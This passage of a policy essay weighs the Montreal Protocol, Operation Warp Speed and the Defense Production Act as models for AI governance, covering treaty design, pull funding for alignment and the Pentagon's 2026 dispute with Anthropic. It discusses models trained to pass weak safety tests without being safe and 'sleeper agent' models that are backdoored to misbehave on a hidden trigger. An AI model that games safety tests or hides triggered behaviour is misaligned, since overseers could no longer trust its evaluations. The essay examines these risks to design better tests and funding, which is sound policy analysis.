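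Miotti replies that it is in no country's interest for anyone, itself included, to build superintelligence. If leaders believed this, they would no longer value winning the race, and the problem would be much more like ozone depletion. Each government would be willing to stop if it were confident that the others had. Much therefore depends on whether leaders accept the argument about risk, and a treaty's penalties cannot persuade them to accept it.

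Even then, the United States would achieve less by acting alone than it did for ozone. It could prevent a large share of the damage to the ozone layer by cutting its own use of CFCs. If it stopped developing superintelligence and China did not, it would gain some time but might be no safer in the end.

Cheating would also matter more under an AI treaty than under the Montreal Protocol. When factories in China broke the CFC-11 ban, the ozone layer recovered a little more slowly, and scientists had time to detect and investigate the violation. An ozone treaty brings most of its benefit even if only nine tenths of the world obeys it, but an agreement against superintelligence could fail completely if one project succeeded in secret. Scientists also couldn't detect a training run by sampling the air, as they can with CFC-11.

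### Provisions an AI treaty could use

Some of the Protocol's rules could still be useful in an AI treaty, even if its circumstances were quite different. The most promising is the power to change limits by a binding vote. If training efficiency keeps improving, a fixed limit on computation will soon be too high, and negotiating an amendment could take years. Hausenloy and colleagues want to lower the limit over time but do not set out a voting procedure. The Protocol's procedure could bring a new limit into force in about a year, since members had to see a proposal six months before the vote and another six months usually passed before the change took effect.

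Governments would have to decide whose votes would count most. The ozone treaty required a majority to represent at least half of the members' consumption. If an AI treaty counted computing capacity in the same way, a country with more than half of it could block any change. Persuading the United States to join might require such a veto, but the veto would remove much of the procedure's advantage over the consensus rule that Scher and colleagues propose.

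Schwab, who leads a research team on AI safety governance, recommends copying the Montreal Protocol's trade measures so that countries that leave would lose, for example, access to members' markets. The payoff example suggests that such restrictions could discourage countries from joining while a treaty has few members, so an AI agreement would probably need the United States, China and the main chip-making countries from the beginning. Setting a minimum level of ratification before the agreement takes effect, like the ozone treaty's two thirds of consumption, would protect the first governments to ratify.

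Any AI treaty would also need exemptions, and these can grow, as they did under the Montreal Protocol for methyl bromide, a poisonous gas that farmers used to sterilise soil. Members had previously exempted chemicals that society needed and could not replace. American farmers lobbied for a looser rule, Jehn writes, and won exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption". They kept using the gas for years, largely on crops such as strawberries, although research had already shown that replacing it would be fairly easy. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, and AI companies would have far more money than strawberry growers to spend on lobbying for more exemptions.

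## Operation Warp Speed and proposals to copy it for AI

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, which made companies give up a product, Operation Warp Speed paid them to bring one to market sooner. The US government announced the programme on 15 May 2020. It aimed for 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021, although a new vaccine usually takes ten years or more. Americans began receiving vaccines on 14 December 2020.

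### Two leaders and six vaccines

The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense ran Operation Warp Speed together. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GlaxoSmithKline, directed the science, and General Gustave Perna directed operations. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues liken the pair to Oppenheimer and Groves in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*. Robert Kadlec, one of the programme's designers, confirmed to them in 2024 that the Manhattan Project was the model. Slaoui and Perna could make most decisions without asking permission and had few limits on spending.

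Like Groves, Warp Speed officials backed several methods at once. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists their selection criteria in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). A vaccine needed good early data, a realistic chance of entering large trials between July and November 2020, and a manufacturing process that could reliably yield more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

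Officials chose six vaccines of three types. Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for the body's cells to make a protein found on the virus. Janssen and AstraZeneca delivered similar instructions inside a weakened cold virus. Sanofi and Novavax used the protein itself, the only type of the three that had already produced licensed vaccines.

Vaccines of the same type tend to fail together, so it was worth funding several types. D'Souza and colleagues illustrate this with estimated odds for 20 candidates. The four strongest each had a 28.8 percent chance of working. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴, or 74.3 percent. But three of the four were of the same type, which lowers the chance to 63.1 percent. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine raises it to 65.8 percent, even though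 the mRNA vaccine had only a 21.6 percent chance of working. That gain was well worth having when the pandemic was costing the United States an estimated $26 billion a day. Funding all 20 candidates would have given an 87.3 percent chance of at least one success, and some economists urged the government to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 of them.

### Buying a vaccine before it exists

A government can support an invention through push funding, which pays for the attempt, usually with a grant, or pull funding, which promises payment for success. An advance purchase agreement is a form of pull funding in which the buyer agrees to purchase a product before anyone knows whether it works. Warp Speed used both kinds of funding. GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) describes the programme's very different contracts with Pfizer and Moderna.

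| | Pfizer | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Federal money for development | None | $430 million, April 2020 |
| First order | 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, July 2020 | 100 million doses for $1.2 billion, August 2020 |
| Price per dose | $19.50 | $12.25, plus $3 if regulators authorised the vaccine by 31 January 2021 |
| When the government paid | On delivery, after authorisation | At milestones along the way, with or without authorisation |
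| Officials allowed inside the factories | No | Yes |
| Another company could take over if the maker gave up | No | Yes |

Including development funding, the government paid almost exactly as much per dose for Moderna's vaccine as for Pfizer's, although Moderna's purchase price was much lower. The $430 million for development adds $4.30 to each of the first 100 million doses, bringing the total to $19.55 with the bonus Moderna earned. The main difference was who bore the risk. Pfizer could afford to wait for its money, while a company as small as Moderna might not have been able to raise enough capital in time.

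Pull funding can be an expensive way to attract unlikely candidates. D'Souza and colleagues imagine two companies that must each spend $1 billion, one with a 50 percent chance of success and the other with a 10 percent chance. The second will take part only for a reward of at least $10 billion, since it expects to collect only one time in ten. If the government offers both companies that reward, it should expect to pay $6 billion (60 percent of $10 billion), whereas covering both companies' costs would take $2 billion.

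With push funding, companies can overstate their costs and officials may fund researchers' pet projects. D'Souza and colleagues cite a recommendation to pay about 85 percent of costs up front and make the rest depend on success.

The government also paid companies to build manufacturing capacity before they knew their trial results. If a vaccine had failed, the money would have been wasted, but by one estimate, having the programme's capacity ready three months sooner was worth $390 billion to the United States.

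DuPont had given its wartime patents to the government, but the vaccine companies kept theirs. Five of the six contracts let the government bring in another manufacturer if a company abandoned its vaccine or went bankrupt, but not if it had quality problems or raised its price. Officials expected competition among the vaccines to keep prices down.

### Four legal tools

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to license a vaccine before anyone can sell it. Once the health secretary has declared an emergency, the FDA can issue an emergency use authorisation, which temporarily permits the use of an unlicensed product. The law requires only that it be reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA set a higher standard, asking for clear and compelling results from at least one large,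 well-designed trial.

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 protected the vaccine makers from lawsuits. After the health secretary issued a declaration under the Act in March 2020, people injured by a covered vaccine generally could not sue its manufacturer unless they could prove wilful misconduct, but they could apply to a federal compensation programme. Copying this protection for AI would be risky. The vaccine makers still had to satisfy the FDA, whereas lawsuits are one of the few things that make an American AI company pay for harm to third parties.

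Officials signed many of the contracts as "other transaction agreements", which avoid the usual federal purchasing rules and let the two sides negotiate their own terms. By the end of 2020, these agreements accounted for about $8.8 billion of the $13 billion committed to vaccines.

By December 2020 officials had also put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act, but shortages continued. One factory reported waiting four to 12 weeks for items that had usually been ready to ship within a week. Some of the most useful help needed little legal force. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory construction, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians.

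### The safety tests that companies kept

Vaccine companies usually finish one stage of testing before paying for the next, partly to limit their losses if the vaccine fails. Phase 1 trials check safety in a small group, phase 2 trials look for early signs that the vaccine works, and phase 3 trials measure its effect in far more people. Under Warp Speed the phases overlapped, and every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1. One company spent three weeks on a review of trial data that would normally have taken six months.

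All six companies still collected safety and antibody results from a small number of people before starting large trials. All six also tested for toxicity in animals, though GAO found that some relied on earlier studies of other vaccines made in the same way. At least half had not finished certain animal studies when they began injecting people. The first two authorisations were based on about two months of follow-up, compared with at least six months for an ordinary licence. According to the FDA, most side effects appear within six weeks.

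The trials could not detect very rare harms, so monitoring after release was an important part of the safety system. After the rollout began, health officials recorded 11.1 severe allergic reactions per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million doses of Moderna's. In April 2021 they recommended pausing use of Janssen's vaccine after six people developed a rare and serious kind of blood clot.

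### Results, and how much credit the programme deserves

The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, Moderna's a week later and Janssen's on 27 February 2021. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were about 95 percent effective in trials. Four of Warp Speed's six candidates eventually won approval in the United States, compared with fewer than 7 percent of past vaccine candidates sponsored outside industry. The comparison is unfair to the earlier candidates, because Warp Speed chose promising ones from experienced companies.

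Manufacturing fell behind schedule. By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. They then made up much of the gap, and by 29 March Pfizer, Moderna and Janssen had released 226 million between them. Distribution was also difficult at first, because states often didn't know how many doses they would get or when.

By April 2021 the government had ordered 1.2 billion doses for about 265 million adults. AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, none of which then had authorisation, were to supply 500 million of those doses. A government should expect a surplus like this when it backs several candidates and most of them do well.

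Estimates of the total cost vary. GAO counted at least $20 billion in commitments by mid-March 2021. The most widely quoted budget is $18 billion, but Kadlec and another official put it at $26 billion to $30 billion.

D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccines prevented 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospital admissions in the United States in their first ten months. Their slides on the same research use an earlier estimate of 140,000 lives saved. Both figures overstate what the programme itself achieved, because Pfizer took no federal money for development and might have finished at about the same time without Warp Speed. The programme deserves credit for the time it saved. Each day saved was worth $26 billion, so it needed to save very little time to be worth its cost.

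Operation Warp Speed was less successful outside vaccines. Officials used many of the same methods for COVID-19 treatments, but with less money and looser coordination. The antibody drugs they backed soon became less effective as the virus evolved. Slaoui left in February 2021, and the work returned to ordinary bureaucratic procedures.

The programme also began after much of the research behind the vaccines had been done. Moderna had received a Defense Department research grant of up to $24.6 million in 2013, and the first human trials of COVID-19 vaccines began before Warp Speed existed. Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do* (2022) credits the mRNA vaccines to decades of earlier research and large private investments. The economics blog supported Warp Speed from the beginning but rejects the idea that federal money could solve many other problems as quickly.

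### When the model works elsewhere

In November 2022 the Federation of American Scientists brought together former Operation Warp Speed leaders and vaccine makers to discuss whether and how others should copy the programme. By early 2023 policymakers were asking for "A Warp Speed, but for Alzheimer’s", according to *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023) by the Institute for Progress (IFP). IFP replied that the programme had suited a particular situation.

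D'Souza and colleagues, two of whom work at IFP, give five conditions. The problem must matter enough for the government to make it a top priority, and it must be urgent. It must need more coordination than one agency can provide. There must be a well-defined technological goal. The market must be unable to deliver the solution, or to deliver it soon enough.

Setting the goal also depends on the state of the science, because officials need to know enough to write a target product profile, a description of what the finished product must do. On a nine-point scale of technological maturity, where 1 is basic research and 9 is a product in ordinary use, D'Souza and colleagues put mRNA vaccines at 6 or 7 just before the pandemic. During the Second World War, an American commission produced a flu vaccine in under two years because scientists had been working towards one since the 1930s. Crash programmes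 for anthrax, which scientists understood less well, failed. D'Souza and colleagues write that "crash programs can consolidate and apply new science, but they rarely generate it."

Alzheimer's disease fits these conditions poorly, since more basic research may be needed and whoever finds a cure will make a fortune without special help. Removing carbon dioxide from the air fits better, because officials could set a target such as $100 a ton and hardly anyone will pay for removal unless a government intervenes. Kendall Hoyt, one of the co-authors, says in Dartmouth's *Accelerating Innovation Based on Pandemic Lessons* (2024) that a mission can help when a problem is urgent and "cannot be solved through traditional market mechanisms".

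These conditions are sensible, but they come from economic reasoning and a few famous programmes. D'Souza and colleagues list the goals and costs of earlier missions, which they found with help from the chatbot Claude, but they do not check whether missions that met all five conditions succeeded more often than others. The conditions are more useful for finding weaknesses in a proposal than for predicting its success.

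Gross and Sampat (2023), in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects*, think people have been copying the wrong wartime programme. For some problems they prefer Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development, which had dozens of projects besides atomic research. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Sampat and Gross, 2021) reports that the office signed more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $7.5 billion in 2020 dollars. The contracts averaged roughly $4 million each, while every first production order under Warp Speed was for $1 billion or more.

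*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, a working paper by Gross and Sampat, discusses four choices facing any such effort: who sets the priorities, how widely to spread the money, who owns the patents, and how much to disrupt other research. Warp Speed concentrated its money on one goal set from above. Vannevar Bush's wartime research office spread its money over many problems, and often let companies keep their patents as long as the armed forces could use the inventions free. Gross and Sampat also warn against generalising too far from the war. Still, Bush's approach looks like the better guide for a field such as alignment, where nobody yet knows which line of research will succeed.

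### Calls for a Warp Speed for AI

People cite Warp Speed in discussions of AI much less often than the Manhattan Project. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, cited it in the Washington Examiner in July 2025 to argue for faster progress. He wanted an automated AI researcher that could compress ten years of progress into one. The government would define the goal and the tests, fund a few ambitious projects, coordinate computing power, and protect the work from spies. He was "certain" that this would succeed within a year, given the right effort.

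Laye's goal is more precise than AGI, but his plan does poorly on the market condition. In 2025 the five biggest American investors in AI spent 19 times the figure usually given for Warp Speed's budget, and they hardly need a federal order to pursue an automated researcher. Governments also have a reason to subsidise vaccines, because vaccination protects strangers and buyers therefore pay less than a vaccine is worth to society. That reason doesn't apply to faster AI research, which may impose risks on strangers, an argument for taxing or restricting it. The strongest part of Laye's plan is the protection against spies, because the companies have little experience of counter-espionage.

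In the foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, its collection of AI proposals, IFP instead cites Warp Speed as an example of "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people from a danger. For example, it wants AI to find and repair software flaws before criminals exploit them, and better systems for detecting new diseases. IFP acknowledges that AI is a general-purpose technology and will need a mixture of policies. IFP's comparison is closer to the original programme than Laye's, because a vaccine is a defence against a threat that is already spreading.

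Advocates of AI safety have rarely used the comparison with Operation Warp Speed. Aschenbrenner makes the clearest call to copy it in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, where he calls for an "Operation Warp Speed for AGI alignment". He recalls that during the pandemic one camp wanted endless lockdowns and another wanted to let the virus spread, until a few influential people promoted a third option, developing vaccines as fast as possible and taking precautions in the meantime. He sees the same two extremes in the argument over whether to shut AI down or press ahead.

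His comparison omits that the companies best placed to work on AI alignment are also racing to build the systems that need it. Nobody was investing billions of dollars in making the virus more infectious while Slaoui's companies worked on vaccines. A successful safety programme might even encourage AI companies to go faster.

| Condition | Automated AI researcher | Alignment of superintelligence | Protecting AI models from theft and sabotage |
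|---|---|---|---|
| National priority | Yes, for those who fear losing to China | Yes, if the danger is real | Yes |
| Urgent | Disputed | Depends on how soon superintelligence arrives | Yes, as models become more powerful |
| Needs unusual coordination | Probably | Yes, among rival companies | Yes, among companies and security agencies |
| Clear goal and mature science | Partly | No | Mostly, though some hardware needs more research |
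| Market will not deliver in time | No | Partly, since companies do some of the work | Yes |

### An advance purchase agreement for alignment

If the government offered $10 billion for a method of aligning superintelligence, it could copy much of the wording of Pfizer's contract, including a fixed price, a delivery date and a right to cancel. But Pfizer's payment depended on the FDA's authorisation, which depended on a trial. Researchers gave some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then counted how many in each group fell ill. If 100 people fall ill in the placebo group and five in an equally large vaccinated group, the vaccine is 95 percent effective, and an ineffective vaccine would almost never produce that result.

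There is no comparable trial for alignment, and a large reward would make a weak test dangerous. In D'Souza and colleagues' example, a company has to spend $1 billion for a 10 percent chance of success, so a $10 billion reward just covers its risk. Suppose the company could instead spend $100 million to train a model to do well on the government's tests without making it safe. The chances of passing in this table are invented.

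| What the company does | Chance of payment | Expected payment | Cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a serious attempt | 10% | $1 billion | $1 billion | Breaks even |
| Trains for a weak test | 20% | $2 billion | $100 million | $1.9 billion profit |
| Trains for a test as strict as a vaccine trial | 0.1% | $10 million | $100 million | $90 million loss |

The government could not solve this by offering a larger reward. With a reward of $20 billion, the serious attempt would have an expected profit of $1 billion, while training for the weak test would have one of $3.9 billion. Training for the test becomes unprofitable only if the chance of passing is below the cost of that training divided by the reward, which is 1 percent in the original example. The company might train for the test in good faith, believing that a model which passes every test is safe.

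A better test would be hard to design, since a trial on a real superintelligence would risk the disaster it was meant to prevent. Testing weaker models is safer, but a method that works on them may not work on a more capable successor. Vaccine officials had a milder version of this problem when they ordered vaccines against the original virus and decided not to pursue ones designed to resist later variants.

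Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, likewise doubts that anyone can describe a solution to alignment precisely enough for a technical prize. He suggests that a funder could instead offer perhaps billions of dollars and let a diverse panel of safety researchers decide whether someone had earned it. That would avoid rewarding a company for passing a flawed test. But experts disagree enormously about the danger from AI, so a company could do excellent work and still doubt that the panel would ever agree to pay, and few companies would borrow money to compete for the prize under those conditions.

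*Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay in favour of pull funding, says the idea has received little discussion in AI safety. The lack of a reliable test may be one reason.

Push funding doesn't require officials to define success in advance, so more of it could help. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each. IFP estimates that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment receives roughly $100 million a year. Moderna's development award alone was more than four times that amount. A government could spend far more on alignment and support many approaches at once. But without something like trial results, its officials would struggle to tell which approaches to drop and which to expand.

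### Targets that a contract could specify

A security contract could have a much better test. IFP proposes a national effort to reach Security Level 5, the top of a published scale for AI systems. A model at that level should be safe from theft or sabotage even by the most capable states. As part of the effort, American intelligence and military hackers would attack important AI systems every three months, using break-ins, deception and insiders' passwords as well as software flaws. IFP does not mention Warp Speed in that proposal, but these exercises could test security as clinical trials tested vaccines.

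The government might order a small secure data centre for $1 billion. The builder would put a dummy model inside, and attackers would have six months to copy or alter it. The centre would also have to run ordinary AI models at close to normal speed, since otherwise the builder could pass the test by disconnecting everything. If the attackers succeeded, nobody would have lost a real model, and the builder could fix the weakness and try again.

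Under the 85 percent split that D'Souza and colleagues cite, the government would pay $850 million of audited costs as work proceeded, and the builder would risk the other $150 million. A builder that thought it had an even chance of passing would need a reward of at least $300 million. The government could pay this in instalments and stop if the centre failed a later attack. Cheap security that only looked good on paper would rarely survive months of expert attacks, so builders would have little reason to try it.

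The market condition is also met. IFP argues that AI companies suffer only part of the harm when someone steals or sabotages a model, and that companies that spend heavily on security fall behind rivals that don't. A purchase agreement would fund protection that customers do not demand.

Passing would not prove that the centre was secure against every state, because a foreign intelligence service might spend years on an attack or know of a flaw that the American team had missed. Some of the technology is also less mature than mRNA vaccines were. IFP wants research to bring new security hardware to at least level 5 on the nine-point maturity scale, so the government would have to pay for more research before ordering the hardware in quantity. IFP also wants the government to own the full-scale centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. The agreements would then be more useful for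 buying components than whole buildings.

In a separate brief, IFP proposes a $250 million pilot on "sleeper agents", models that someone has sabotaged to behave badly when a hidden trigger appears. Here too, a contract could include a fair test. Government experts could sabotage some models, leave others alone, and pay for a tool that reliably told them apart. The untouched models would serve as a placebo group. But a tool that finds sabotage by people might miss a harmful goal that a model developed on its own during training, so even a very good tool would solve only part of the alignment problem.

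Delaney suggests another product, a device that would let an existing data centre run AI models but not train them. A funder could offer an advance market commitment, a promise to buy from any company whose product meets a published standard. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major killer of children. By 2020 three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received one.

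Engineers could test Delaney's device by trying to train a model on the modified chips and measuring how much training slowed. No AI company would buy such a device for its own benefit, so it would have almost no market without a government order. The device would also help to enforce the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, under which inspectors could require slow connections between chips, also to slow training.

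## The Defense Production Act and emergency powers over AI companies

An American president who wanted to run AI development the way Groves ran the Manhattan Project would have fewer powers over industry than Roosevelt had. Today the most important of these powers come from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. The original Act had seven titles, which let a president direct production, requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control credit. Congress let four of the titles lapse in 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2024).

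Most of the Act's remaining powers are temporary. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, but let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The latest extension, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), lasts until 11 December 2026. A president planning a long AI programme could not count on having these powers throughout.

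### What the three remaining titles compel

Title I, the coercive part of the act, lets the president put government orders ahead of everyone else's, as officials did for vaccine supplies in 2020. Priority orders are rated either DO or the higher DX. Suppose a supplier can ship 1,000 AI servers a month and ordinary customers have ordered all of them. If the government places a DX order for 100 and a DO order for 300, the supplier must fill those first, and its other customers get 600 servers and wait for the rest. The government still pays for what it takes, but a company that wilfully refuses a priority order commits a crime.

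Title I also covers allocation, or control over who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War but has hardly used the power since. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its defence needs in any other way without causing appreciable hardship.

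Title III offers companies financial incentives rather than compelling them. The president can make loans, guarantee private ones, pay subsidies and promise to buy a product, much as the government did with vaccines. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025) examined agencies that made 222 such investments from fiscal 2018 to 2024, worth about $3.2 billion in total. That is less than one percent of what five American companies invested in AI and data centres in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for the Act in fiscal 2027, but even that would be small beside private spending.

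Under Title VII, officials can require companies to answer surveys about their industry, and the president can recruit a reserve of business executives for government service. Officials can also arrange voluntary agreements, in which competitors cooperate on a defence problem with some protection from antitrust law. On 11 June 2026 President Trump made the formal finding needed to begin such agreements for munitions and supply chains. Days later Michael Cadenazzi, a senior Pentagon official, said the agreements would let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*).

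### The steel seizure case

The Korean War, which prompted the Act, also led to the leading case on what a president can do without Congress. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Act still allowed the government to requisition property, but government lawyers said the procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis. Truman relied on his general powers as president instead. In June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The companies got their mills back, and the workers struck for about seven weeks.

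Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. Truman's seizure fell into the weakest category, because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes.

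A president who seized an AI company's data centres or model weights would probably have a weaker legal case than Truman did, since Congress has dropped the requisition power from the Act. A few other laws still allow the government to take over factories, mainly in wartime. But *Youngstown* gives a company little protection against an order that Congress has authorised. If Title I covers what the government wants from an AI company, the president is acting in the category where Jackson considered presidential power strongest. A serious legal dispute would therefore probably be about what Title I covers.

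### The 2023 reporting rule

President Biden was the first to use the Act on AI developers. His Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Act's mildest power, Title VII's authority to gather information. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times as many as GPT-4 needed, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of tests in which staff tried to make the model misbehave. The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters.

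*AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported the start of the scheme in January 2024. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Judging by Berg and Ho's comparison, training Grok 3, which was released the following month, took about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the threshold.

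The rule did not require any model to be safe, and officials could not use it to stop a training run, but some Republicans still called it overreach. It did not last long, which shows how little an executive order can guarantee, because one president can revoke another's in a day. But officials had set a precedent for applying the Act to AI, and the next administration threatened to use it far more aggressively.

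### The threat against Anthropic

Anthropic had sold its model Claude to the military under a contract that banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. In mid-February a senior official told reporters that the department was close to labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would force military contractors to cut ties with it. The official promised to "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand like this", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

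Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until that Friday to agree. He threatened either to apply the label or to invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused. News reports differ on how he would have used the Act. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) says he would have made the company tailor its model to the military's needs. Grantham-Philips' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, from the Associated Press, describes a narrower threat to give the military wider authority to use Anthropic's existing products.

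The difference matters a good deal in law. Rozenshtein, who thinks Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, considers both versions. If the government wanted the same model without the contract's restrictions, it could argue that it was buying an existing product on new terms. It could cite the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company can normally refuse a priority order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein finds neither argument decisive but thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

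Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has become sceptical of officials who find vast powers in vague laws, and relied on that principle when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein also compares the threat to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to give courts that authority. But the FBI was relying on a much weaker statute, so the comparison helps Anthropic only a little. Anthropic might also have argued that its training choices are speech, a question the courts have not settled.

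No court ruled on any of this, because Hegseth carried out his other threat instead. Anthropic refused his terms on 26 February. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

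The company sued in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her as writing that if the worry was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude". Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that she ruled in August that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on AI.

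On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the department, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a security risk under a 2018 law on the safety of government purchases. The decision did not overturn Lin's ruling, because the Washington court does not hear appeals from her court. Anthropic was considering its next step, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

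Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because an order under Title I would have implied that the country's defence needed Claude, while the label implied that Claude endangered it. The government's need for compulsion also looks doubtful in hindsight. By May 2026 the department had agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

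Officials can benefit from threatening an order even if it might fail in court. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who observes that having a potential power available is sometimes enough leverage. Other AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. A company with less money or resolve than Anthropic might have given in before the case reached a judge.

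### Voluntary commitments

The White House has taken a much gentler approach to safety than to military contracts. On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruling, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no dates, but the administration announced some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

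| What each company has agreed to do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

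The accord remains voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet every deadline in the table without learning whether its models are safe. It goes further than Biden's rule, which asked only for information, by asking for outside auditors and safety controls. But Biden's rule was mandatory for any company that trained a large enough model.

Secrecy is a further weakness of the voluntary approach. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the government developed a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable AI systems before others get access to them. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy organisations asked Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process. Unless outsiders can see what companies have promised, they cannot judge whether the companies are complying.

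An advantage of voluntary commitments is that they don't depend on stretching a law written for steel and copper to cover AI. They would also survive if the Act lapsed on 11 December. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force, which gives companies some reason to keep their commitments.

AI companies that agreed among themselves to delay a risky training run might face an antitrust suit, a problem that the accord leaves open. The Act's own provision for voluntary agreements could protect them, and it is one of the few provisions in the Act that never expire. But Congress wrote it to help companies prepare for emergencies and expand production. Sharing information about attacks on AI models would easily fit that purpose, though a pact to build less powerful models would be much harder to justify.

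### What a declared emergency would change

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency". Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare a national emergency, so the speech changed no law. Sanders was calling on Congress to act, and he wants it to pass his bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

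Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency gains only the powers that other laws reserve for emergencies, and must say which of those laws the government will use. More than a hundred such provisions cover subjects from military construction to public health, but none lets a president ban a kind of AI or license the companies that build it. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but usually needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

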